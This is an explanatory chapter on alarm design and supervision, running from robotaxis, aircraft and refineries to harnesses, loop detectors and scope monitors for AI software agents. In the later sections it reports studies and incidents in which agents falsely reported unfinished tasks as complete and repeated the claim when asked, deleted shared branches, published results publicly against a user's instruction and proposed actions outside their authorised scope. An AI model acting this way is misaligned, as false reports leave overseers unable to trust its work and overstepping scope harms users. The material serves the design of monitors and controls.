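A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes Waymo driverless taxis that stopped operating and blocked traffic. Waymo designed its cars to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals successfully. However, so many requested confirmation at once that some answers came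 late, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Requesting remote help is a reasonable fallback when one car cannot determine how to proceed, but it works badly when the same event affects hundreds of cars. Suppose 20 remote staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They easily handle an ordinary rate of 10 a minute. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait seven and a half minutes.

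Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A monitor inside each car would have detected little wrong, because the car was waiting for an answer as designed. The problem was visible in the number of stationary cars, the rate of new requests and the age of the oldest unanswered request. An operator who monitors these figures across the fleet can stop sending cars into the affected area while staff can still keep up with requests.

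According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, some stationary robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may therefore have to release particular cars first, because answering requests in the order they arrive could give a car permission to proceed while another still blocks it.

Waymo said within days that it would improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Fewer requests to remote staff would shorten the queue, but a car also needs a plan for when nobody answers. After a set time, it could move to the nearest safe stopping place, if it can get there without help. Such a plan matters most when the event that causes the car's uncertainty also cuts its connection to remote staff. Koopman argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake,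 which could disable traffic signals and phone networks while emergency vehicles need the same streets.

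## Alarms and the people who receive them

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars correctly sent requests for help, but its remote staff could not keep up with them. Someone who receives an alarm has to notice it, work out what is wrong and choose a response. The time these steps take is the decision time in the time budget, and the alarm's design can shorten or lengthen each step.

### From detection to instruction

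Many detections don't need an alarm. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and give operators enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. If nobody can say what the operator should do about a message, the system should log it without raising an alarm.

The time an operator needs to respond also determines where to set the alarm. Suppose a delivery drone must turn back before its battery falls below 20%, and it uses 2% a minute. If the operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm, check the route and send the command, the alarm must sound at 24% or higher. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), an international standard for plants such as refineries, uses the terms consequence threshold, allowable response time and alarm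 setpoint for these quantities.

The FAA replaced its 1977 regulations for airliner flight-deck alerts, which were written around coloured lights, with a rule that took effect in January 2011. The current text, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (FAA, 2022), requires every alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do. It ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and act.

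| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Later, if at all | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. In the FAA's lost-link study, an air traffic controller who had only a visual alert overlooked it, a small "T" on his screen.

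The FAA's accompanying guide, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), explains how manufacturers can meet the rule. A general chime and a red light are too slow for the most urgent dangers, because the pilots then have to look for the cause. A ground-proximity warning therefore has its own voice message, such as "pull up". Most other alerts should direct the crew to the correct checklist, which some aircraft display automatically.

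The ranking depends on what the crew has to do, so the same fault can rank differently on different aircraft. The crew may not need an alert if one of several identical sensors fails, but they need one if the aircraft's only sensor fails. The operator of a delivery fleet could rank alarms the same way. A drone heading out of its operational volume towards a crowd would trigger a warning, and a weakening radio link would trigger a caution. A worn propeller that can wait until the drone lands would need only an advisory.

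### Suppressing secondary alarms

One fault can trigger many alarms. If a mobile network fails while 40 drones are using it, the operator may receive 40 lost-link alarms within a few seconds. The FAA's guide recommends combining such alarms into a single higher-level alert. The operator would then see one alarm for the network, with a list of the affected drones.

The software should suppress only the alarms that the fault explains. If one of the 40 drones also leaves its geofence, the geofence alarm still has to sound, because the network failure does not explain the departure. Each suppressed alarm should stay on the list, because a drone may remain silent after the network recovers.

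Manual suppression is riskier, because people silence alarms that annoy them and then forget. The FAA rule lets the crew silence a faulty alert that interferes with safe flying, but the control must be hard to operate by accident or out of habit, and the flight deck must clearly show that the alert is off. When pilots fly below the height at which a terrain warning system starts to alert, the warnings can become a nuisance, and some pilots switch off the sound. In a notice described in AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts*, the FAA warns that this can lead a crew to fly a controllable aircraft into the ground, especially if the weather deteriorates.

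Process plants use a safer method called shelving, in which the operator hides a nuisance alarm for a limited time and it then returns automatically. A designer could similarly limit how long a drone operator can silence a geofence alarm while working close to the boundary.

### How many alarms one person can handle

Most of the benchmarks for control rooms in process plants come from the American standard ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their targets together.

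| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in 10 minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | about 80%, 15% and 5% | not specified |

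The target of one alarm every ten minutes allows an operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover, which the IChemE Safety Centre expects to take about ten minutes on average. That rate equals 144 alarms a day, of which about seven would be high priority.

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five. Floods can occur even when the average alarm rate is on target. A console that received 144 alarms a day would meet the target for the average, but if they all arrived within one hour, its operator would face 24 alarms every ten minutes, and the console would spend about 4% of the day in flood.

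Many plants have missed even the target for the average alarm rate. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third met the EEMUA target, another quarter received one or two alarms every ten minutes, and roughly two in five received more. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* describes thousands of alarms a day as common in the chemical industry. It adds that people can perhaps handle ten simple alarms in ten minutes for a short time.

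Alarm systems usually fail people during a major upset, when they are needed most. In July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For several hours, alarms arrived at a rate of more than one every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Several operators did not notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled and led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms. Even split equally, that was 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate that counts as a flood.

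The IChemE Safety Centre's targets suit large plants with central control rooms, and the Centre advises other industries to adjust them. A drone supervisor may be able to deal with an alarm in 20 seconds, but may also have only 20 seconds before harm occurs, so the number of alarms that can arrive at once matters more than the average number per ten minutes. EEMUA has since updated its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

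### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

A low alarm rate does not mean that the alarms are usually right. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, a detector catches 99% of these faults, and it also raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the operator can expect 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones:

**share of alarms that are real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 100) = 0.98%**

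The detector misses only one fault in 100, but only about one in 100 of its alarms is real. As with the phi detector, the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the fault's base rate, which is how often the fault occurs.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| The detector catches every fault | 1.0% |
| Faults occur once in 1,000 hours | 9% |
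| False alarms occur once in 1,000 hours | 9% |
| False alarms occur once in 10,000 hours | 50% |

False alarms outnumber real ones by 100 to one, so catching the last 1% of faults makes almost no difference to how much the operator trusts an alarm. For half of all alarms to be real, false alarms have to be about as rare as faults. The same arithmetic applies to monitors that watch software agents.

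Adding vehicles makes alarms more frequent but does not reduce the share that are false. An operator with 50 of these vehicles would hear a false alarm every two hours on average and a real one about every 200 hours. This rate is far below the process-industry limit of one alarm in ten minutes, but 99% of the alarms would be false.

A second check can help if it uses different evidence. Suppose software checks the vehicle's position against a separate sensor's reading after each alarm, and this rejects 95% of the false alarms and 2% of the real ones. Real alarms then make up about 16% of those that reach the operator, who learns of 97% of the faults instead of 99%. The check also takes time, so it is suitable only if the time budget allows it.

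### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People tend to answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. In a paper on hospital alarms, Bach and colleagues (2018) report from earlier research that if 90% of alarms are true, people respond to about 90% of them.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested how the reliability of alarms affects people's responses to them. Students worked on a demanding main task while alarms sounded that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none. Matching is a poor strategy when the person cannot tell which alarms are true, because the ignored alarms are as likely to be true as the answered ones.

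If operators behave this way, a more sensitive detector can lead them to act on fewer faults. The chance that someone acts on a fault is the chance that the detector raises an alarm multiplied by the chance that the operator responds to it. With the detector from the base-rate example, an operator whose response rate exactly matched the share of real alarms would respond to about 1% of alarms, and so act on about 1% of faults. A less sensitive setting might catch only 80% of faults but raise a false alarm just once in 10,000 hours. About 44% of its alarms would be real, so the same operator would respond to 44% of them and act on about 36% of faults. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiment did not test anything close to 99% false alarms.

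False alarms may harm performance more than missed detections. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had participants track a target while an imperfect automatic aid monitored for system faults. An aid that tended to raise false alarms reduced overall performance more than one that tended to miss faults. The false alarms made participants less willing to act on an alarm or to assume that all was well when none sounded.

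Laboratory results don't always carry over to experienced staff. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 real alerts from US air traffic control. The alerts warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

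The controllers could check each alert against their own understanding of the traffic, which a student listening to an alarm in a laboratory could not do. More than half of their alerts were also correct. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled people can tolerate many false alarms if they can check them quickly, but it gives little support for a system in which 99% of alarms are false.

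There is also a sound argument for accepting false alarms when a miss would be catastrophic. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *H* is the harm that a response would prevent and *C* is the cost of responding, then responding is worthwhile when:

***p* × *H* > *C***

When one alarm in 100 is real, a response is worthwhile if the fault would cause harm of more than about 100 times the cost of responding. Spending 50 cents of an operator's time on a 30-second look at a camera is worthwhile even if the fault would cause only $100 of damage. Stopping a factory for an hour at a cost of $50,000 is worthwhile only if the fault could cause more than $5 million of harm. The operator should therefore start with the cheapest check that can show whether the alarm is real, if there is time for one.

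The cost *C* must also include the effect on later alarms. According to Bach and colleagues, hospital staff usually set alarms on a "better-safe-than-sorry" basis, with limits based on the general population rather than the individual patient. Each setting may be reasonable by itself, but together they can make staff less attentive to alarms. Researchers have suggested that this alarm fatigue is the biggest contributor to harmful events involving alarms. Setting limits for each patient could remove some false alarms without making the system less sensitive to real changes.

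Frequent false alarms can affect people in opposite ways. *New cockpit warning and alert systems*, from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), considers a monitor that checks whether an aircraft is following its cleared route. If the monitor raises too many false alerts, the crew might ignore a correct one or act on an alert without checking that it is valid. The paper also lists the risk that crews rely on the monitor so much that they miss a deviation when it gives no alert. Training people simply to trust the alarm more would reduce the first risk but increase the other two.

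### One operator, many vehicles

An operator supervising several vehicles may be busy helping one when another's alarm sounds. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) measured this effect in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, which largely flew themselves but sometimes needed new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants' performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse. The researchers suggest that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

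Waiting times rise steeply at about the same point. Suppose requests arrive at random from a large fleet and take 30 seconds each on average to handle. By a standard queueing formula, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is:

**average wait = handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*)**

Here *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. The average wait is 30 seconds when *u* is 50%, 70 seconds at 70%, and four and a half minutes at 90%. An operator who looks only moderately busy can therefore respond too slowly to an urgent alarm, unless that alarm can interrupt the current task.

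Robotaxi figures suggest that operators may work close to this limit. In November 2023 Cruise said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, an assistant would be busy for between 30% of a shift (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%). These are the company's own averages, and some sessions may not have needed the assistant's full attention.

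If ten operators who are each busy 70% of the time take requests from a single queue instead of separate ones, the average wait falls from 70 seconds to about two, because all ten are rarely busy at once. This works only while the vehicles need help at unrelated times, which Waymo's did not during the power cut.

An operator who takes the next request in a shared queue knows little about the vehicle that sent it. HSE describes a similar problem in process plants with distant control rooms, where communication often suffers and operators can lose the overview they had when they worked close to the equipment. The request should therefore include what the operator needs to decide, such as the last 20 seconds of video, the action the vehicle proposes, and the time left before it has to stop.

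A company can estimate the largest safe fleet per operator by adding up the handling times, but it also has to test overlapping alarms. For example, it can have two simulated drones leave their geofences 5 seconds apart. If the operator needs 8 seconds to handle the first, the second waits 3 seconds before anyone looks at it, and its margin has to include the distance it flies in that time.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

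Knight Capital was a US broker whose automated systems handled about a tenth of the trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one of them cost the firm more than $460 million, although warnings had started almost an hour and a half before trading opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

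Knight Capital had installed new software for its order router, the system that splits customers' orders and sends the parts to stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated this code. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the function that stopped the old code when an order was complete, and had not retested the code afterward. The eighth server would therefore keep sending orders after a customer's order was complete.

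From about 8:01 a.m., orders for early trading caused an internal system at Knight to send emails that identified the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the name of the old code. A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

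Knight's emails had almost none of the features of a useful alarm. They went to people's inboxes with no separate signal and no defined response. They also repeated the same fault about 11 times every ten minutes, which would count as an alarm flood in a refinery. A better system would have combined them into one high-priority alarm with a running count and sent it to a named person, with instructions to keep the new software out of use until someone found the cause. The SEC concluded that including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

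After the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the open, but the screen they used gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit. If they built up at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second.

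The account also held positions from other sources, which made the cause hard to find. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old code too.

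The emails left someone 89 minutes to investigate before the market opened, which was probably enough time to stop the router. Once trading began, Knight lost money so quickly that only an automatic stop could have kept the loss small. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide exposure limit that would block further orders. One of the firm's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies, triggered when losses or profits passed a limit.

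## Software agents that hang, loop or misreport their progress

Like Knight's order router, a software agent works in a loop and needs a signal that the job is complete. An agent usually gets this signal from the language model itself.

### How an agent runs and where it can stop

The harness is the ordinary software around a language model that runs its tool calls and records them. When a coding agent fixes a bug, for example, the process is:

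1. The harness sends the model the task, a list of tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to run the tests, or with plain text.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation to the model, which chooses the next call.
5. The run ends when the model replies without a tool call, calls a special "finish" tool or reaches a limit.

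The *Agent* page in the documentation for OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, calls this the reasoning-action loop. The loop can fail in at least five ways.

| Failure | What happens | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hung tool | The tool returns no result, so the harness never calls the model again | A tool call with no result |
| Exhausted budget | The agent reaches a limit on steps, time or cost before it finishes | Normal work that ends abruptly |
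| Repeating loop | The agent keeps making calls that achieve nothing | A steady flow of calls and results |
| Wait for an absent person | The agent needs an answer or a login that nobody provides | A question as the last entry, or repeated attempts to get past the obstacle |
| False report of completion | The model reports unfinished work as finished | A normal ending |

The harness can send heartbeats on time during all of these failures. If it sends one every 10 seconds and a tool hangs for three hours, an observer receives 1,080 normal heartbeats. These show only that the harness is running. The warehouse robot's heartbeats likewise continued after its obstacle detection had stopped. Adding the number of the last completed step to each heartbeat would reveal the hung tool, because the number would stop rising. It would not reveal a repeating loop, because the agent would still be completing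 steps.

### Tools that hang

A timeout on each tool call lets the harness detect a tool that returns nothing, but the tool may have finished without the agent registering it. In *Cursor hangs executing a snippet "agent is waiting for a command"*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes short commands that hang in the agent but finish in under a second in an ordinary terminal. According to a reply, this is a known class of bugs in which the command runs but Cursor does not receive the completion signal.

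Users have reported a similar fault in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A log in *Antigravity doesn't detect when a command is done* shows a command finishing at 09:28:17, but a status check 19 seconds later still returned "running". In another post, *Bug*, the agent repeats the status check until the user cancels the run. The harness could avoid this by also checking with the operating system whether the process still exists, which bypasses the faulty status tool.

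When a tool call times out, the harness should tell the model that the outcome is unknown, not that the call failed. If the call was making a payment, the payment may already have gone through, and a second attempt could send the money twice.

### Limits on steps, time and cost

The simplest protection against a run that never ends is a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists step limits in several agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports default limits of 5 steps in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, 20 in Vercel's AI SDK and 500 in OpenHands.

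At 10 seconds per step, a 500-step limit stops a loop after 83 minutes and a 20-step limit stops it after just over 3 minutes, but the lower limit would also end many legitimate tasks. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)*, the documentation for a small automation tool, notes that a step or time budget cannot distinguish a productive loop from a stuck one.

A step limit is also a poor limit on cost, because the harness normally sends the whole conversation again at every step. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the first request contains *c* tokens and each step adds *k*, the total input after *n* steps is:

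**total input = *nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2**

If an agent's input starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each step, 50 steps use about 1.5 million input tokens and 500 steps use about 127 million. Ten times as many steps use 86 times as much input, unless the harness shortens the conversation. A developer who wants to limit spending should set a separate limit in tokens or money.

The limit must also cover any loop that restarts the agent. For example, if an agent is limited to 10 steps per run but another program restarts it whenever its answer fails a check, the restarts can continue forever.

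### Loops that have no effective limit

Hou and colleagues looked for infinite agentic loops in 6,549 Python projects that use language-model agents. They define such a loop as a cycle that can keep calling models, tools or other agents without an effective limit.

The program IAL-Scan analyses source code without running it. It translates code written for any of eight frameworks into a common description, then builds a graph of which parts of the code can lead to which others. It searches the graph for cycles that can repeatedly make costly calls or add to the stored conversation, and checks whether a limit covers each whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, because the model may never produce the required output.

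This analysis found 340 candidates. A language model filtered them down to 74 findings, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. The most common faults were:

- unlimited retries after an error (17)
- unlimited tool calls (16)
- conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14)

In one confirmed case, a project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the program can parse the answer. In another, an NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. Neither loop limits the number of attempts. The second also uses more tokens on each attempt, because the conversation grows.

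The findings show that these loops could run indefinitely, but not that any have done so. The loops affect fewer than 1% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. When Hou and colleagues reviewed alerts from two other methods, they found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. They also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons the code does not reveal. The filtering step is also somewhat unreliable, as three runs on the same candidates retained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults.

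### Testing for repeats and for changes

A detector can stop many loops before the budget runs out by looking for repeated tool calls. It converts each call's tool name and arguments into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the input is the same. It stores the hashes of recent calls and raises an alarm when one appears too often. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* describes a test that triggers on the third identical call in a row.

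Some legitimate work also consists of identical calls. In the following invented run, an agent builds a new version of a program and then tries to install it. The repeat test raises an alarm at the fourth identical call among the last ten. The state test does so only if those calls also returned the same result.

| Call | Request | Result | Identical calls | Identical calls with the same result |
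|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start build | Started | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Check build | 20% done | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Check build | 45% done | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Check build | 70% done | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Check build | 95% done | **4 (false alarm)** | 1 |
| 6 | Check build | Finished | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | Install | Disk full | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Install | Disk full | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | Install | Disk full | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | Install | Disk full | **4 (correct alarm)** | **4 (correct alarm)** |

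Calls 2 to 6 are polling, which means repeatedly checking whether something has finished. Both tests catch the failed installation at call 10, but the repeat test also interrupts the healthy build.

*Tool-loop detection*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes a feature that checks for both repeated tool calls and repeated results. With the default thresholds, the agent gets a warning after 10 identical calls, and OpenClaw blocks further calls after 20 only if the results are also identical. The feature is off by default, although a narrower check still runs after the harness shortens an overlong conversation.

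The state test depends on what the result contains. If the build tool returned only "running", the test would classify a healthy build as stuck. The harness could instead check whether something else is changing, such as the length of the build log, or replace the polling with one call that waits for the build to finish and has its own timeout. Irrelevant changes can make a stuck agent appear healthy. If every "disk full" message included the current time, no two results would match, so OpenClaw ignores details such as a command's duration and process number.

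A test that counts repeated calls can miss longer cycles. In a window of 30 calls, an agent that cycles through four different calls makes each one at most eight times, which is below OpenClaw's warning threshold of 10. OpenClaw also has a separate test for alternating patterns, but it covers only cycles of two calls.

To catch longer cycles, the harness can measure progress on the task itself. For a coding agent, it could record the lowest number of failing tests so far, much as a robot's monitor records the shortest remaining route, and raise an alarm if 30 calls bring no improvement. This check also catches an agent that keeps changing the code without fixing anything, though it may interrupt one that needs a long time to understand the problem.

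The detector also needs a rule for what counts as a repeat. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* counts five identical calls in one turn as one call, because the model has not yet received a result that could change its next choice. The count resets when the inputs change, but not when the model uses other tools in between. OpenRouter also warns that without a rule for stopping the run, the model can keep retrying a blocked call until another limit ends the run.

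The threshold for repeated calls should depend on the harm each call can do. Reading the same file 20 times wastes a little money, but even two identical payments may be too many.

### The OpenHands stuck detector

OpenHands turns its detector on by default. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* gives five rules:

| Pattern | When the detector reports the agent as stuck |
|---|---|
| Repeated action | The same action produces the same result at least 4 times |
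| Repeated error | The same action causes an error at least 3 times |
| Monologue | The agent sends at least 3 messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress |
| Alternation | Two pairs of actions and results alternate for at least 6 cycles |
| Context-window errors | The conversation repeatedly exceeds the amount of text the model can process |

In the invented run, the second rule would catch the failed installation one call earlier, at call 9. None of the rules would interrupt the polling, because each check of the build returns a different percentage.

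The detector compares each action's tool, content and "thought", the text in which the model explains its choice. It may therefore treat identical calls as different actions if the model words its explanation differently each time. Comparing only the tool and content would prevent this.

The detector examines only the history since the last user message, which is sensible when a person has just given new instructions. But if another program automatically sends "continue" as the user every few steps, the count restarts each time. An earlier version of OpenHands considered the whole history when the agent ran unattended.

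### Replies without a tool call

A reply that contains only text can mean that the agent has finished, has a question, or has announced its next step without taking it. Wang and colleagues examined how 17 agent frameworks decide when to stop and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model. In several of these, the signal is a reply without a tool call.

As of August 2026, the OpenHands source code gives a run the status "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call. The code defines "finished" as having completed the current task. Only the stuck detector assigns the separate "stuck" status, and a single reply without a tool call matches none of its five rules. If an agent replied "Next I will run the tests" and made no call, the run would therefore be marked "finished", and a supervisor who looked only at the status would see a successful run.

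An agent that needs a person's help may also keep working without making progress. *Cursor AI Agent Gets Stuck in Diagnostic Loop Instead of Completing Tasks* describes an agent that had to publish code but was not logged in. It repeatedly searched files and ran commands to find out why it was blocked. The harness could give the agent a tool for requesting help and record the run as waiting for a person. That status needs its own timeout, because nobody may be there to answer at night.

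### Asking the agent to report its progress

An explicit progress report would make text replies less ambiguous if the model reported correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent solves problems for a simulated customer. They instructed the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels:

- more information needed
- ready to act
- something changed but the task is unfinished
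- completed

They replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated system and read its state to find the correct label. Of the 11 models that ran all the telephone-support tasks, four usually left the label out. The table gives the share of correct labels for five of the other seven.

| Model | Before acting | During the task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
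| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |

The figures for Sol and Astra include labels with extra formatting around them. When only exactly formatted labels counted, Astra scored zero at every stage, so a harness that required the exact format would have received no valid report from it.

For the five models that did worst during the task, 82 to 90% of the wrong but correctly formatted labels named a stage the agent had already passed. Most of the rest marked the task as completed too early, which is the more harmful error if the harness then stops the run. Astra's errors came after completion, when it still reported the task as unfinished. Some of these may reflect a disagreement about what "completed" means. In 20 tasks the correct final step was to transfer the customer to a person, and a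 model could reasonably treat the customer's problem as still open.

A second experiment used 12 scripted tasks so the researchers could choose exactly when a report was due. Six of seven models reported significantly less reliably before completion than after, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. The models often left out the report or made another tool call instead. Telling the models the true stage of the task generally did not close the gap, and a reminder improved the results by at most 9 points. In most of these tests, the models did little or no reasoning before each reply, but turning reasoning on for four models did not fix the problem.

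An agent's reports can also change when the task does not. The researchers removed the tool needed for the remaining step and stated that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models, although the step was still undone. Some of these reports may have meant that the model had nothing left to do itself. Supervisors should still be especially careful with reports of completion that follow the loss of a tool.

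Asking an agent again about the state of its task is not a reliable check. In one follow-up, six models that had wrongly reported completion were asked directly about the state of the task. All 820 answers repeated that it was complete.

### Checking the task itself

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of deciding when to stop. Eight models each attempted 12 scripted tasks six times under each arrangement. A run counted as stalled if the agent returned control to a simulated user who had nothing to add.

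| What decides whether the run continues | Tasks completed | Runs stalled |
|---|---|---|
| The model's progress label | 41% | 33% |
| Whether the reply contains a tool call | 54% | 46% |
| The task's actual state | 41% | 59% |
| The task's actual state, with permission to use default values | 81% | 19% |

With progress labels, another 23% of runs ended because the label was missing, and about 2% because the model reported completion too early. Checking the actual state removed both problems, but did not by itself help the agent continue. The highest completion rate came when the harness also told the agent to proceed with the information it had and use defaults for the rest. The simulated user in the first two arrangements gave the same permission, so that permission does not explain the whole improvement. Because the arrangements also differed in other instructions, the experiment cannot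 isolate the effect of the state check.

An agent can reasonably use a default when the user doesn't say how long a meeting should be, but not when the user doesn't say which database to delete. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which questions the agent may answer for itself.

The harness also needs a way to check that a task is complete without relying on the agent's account. If an agent reports that it has moved 12,000 customer records, the harness can count the records in the new database and compare a sample with the originals. For a bug fix, it can run tests that the agent cannot edit. Some tasks, such as writing a market analysis, have no simple test, so the harness should record the result as "reported complete, not checked". A supervisor can then distinguish that run from one that passed its test, ran out of budget or is still waiting for an answer.

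## Judging whether a software agent is still within its authority

An agent can finish its task correctly and still exceed its authority. Suppose it moves 12,000 customer records to a new database, as the user asked, and then deletes the old database to save money. The record counts match and the tests pass, but nobody agreed to the deletion. To detect this, a monitor needs to know the agent's scope, meaning what the user has explicitly or implicitly authorised the agent to do in this task.

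### Why scope is harder to write down than a geofence

Unlike a geofence, an agent's scope depends on three things that can disagree:

- technical permissions, meaning what the agent's accounts and passwords let it do
- written policy, such as a company rule against changing live systems on a Friday
- what the user meant by the request

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a security test of a helpdesk website. The request let the agent read the tickets visible to one account but forbade it to change who owned a ticket. The agent found an internal function for reassigning tickets and proposed using it on a hidden ticket. Only the request ruled this out, because the website's documentation listed the function and a general policy would be unlikely to mention it.

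Requests are often vague as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Instructions can also conflict. In a case from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an agent published its results on a public website, as the task's instructions said to, although the user had told it to post them only on an internal messaging service.

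Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an operating envelope for agents with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety conditions, regulations and a level of autonomy. In their example, an agent that monitors a financial firm for money laundering may flag a transaction or file a report, but may not approve a loan. It must verify a customer's identity before opening an account record, and it has to consult a person when it is uncertain. The test for compliance is:

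**at every step, the action is permitted, the subject is in scope, and every safety condition and regulation holds**

This envelope describes the agent's job and stays the same when a particular user adds "but don't contact the customer", so a monitor must also have the user's request. The table compares three kinds of detector that use this information differently.

| | Rules over tool calls | Model that judges each action | Trajectory monitor |
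|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The tool's name and arguments, sometimes with the agent's current state | The proposed call and the user's request, often with earlier calls | The whole run so far: requests, calls, results and often the agent's written reasoning |
| Decision | Allow, block or ask a person | Allow, block or ask a person | Continue, alert a person or pause the run |
| Cost | Milliseconds per call, plus the work of writing rules | From under $1 to about $18 per 1,000 calls in tests by Caldwell and colleagues | Rises steeply with the length of the run if the monitor rereads it often |
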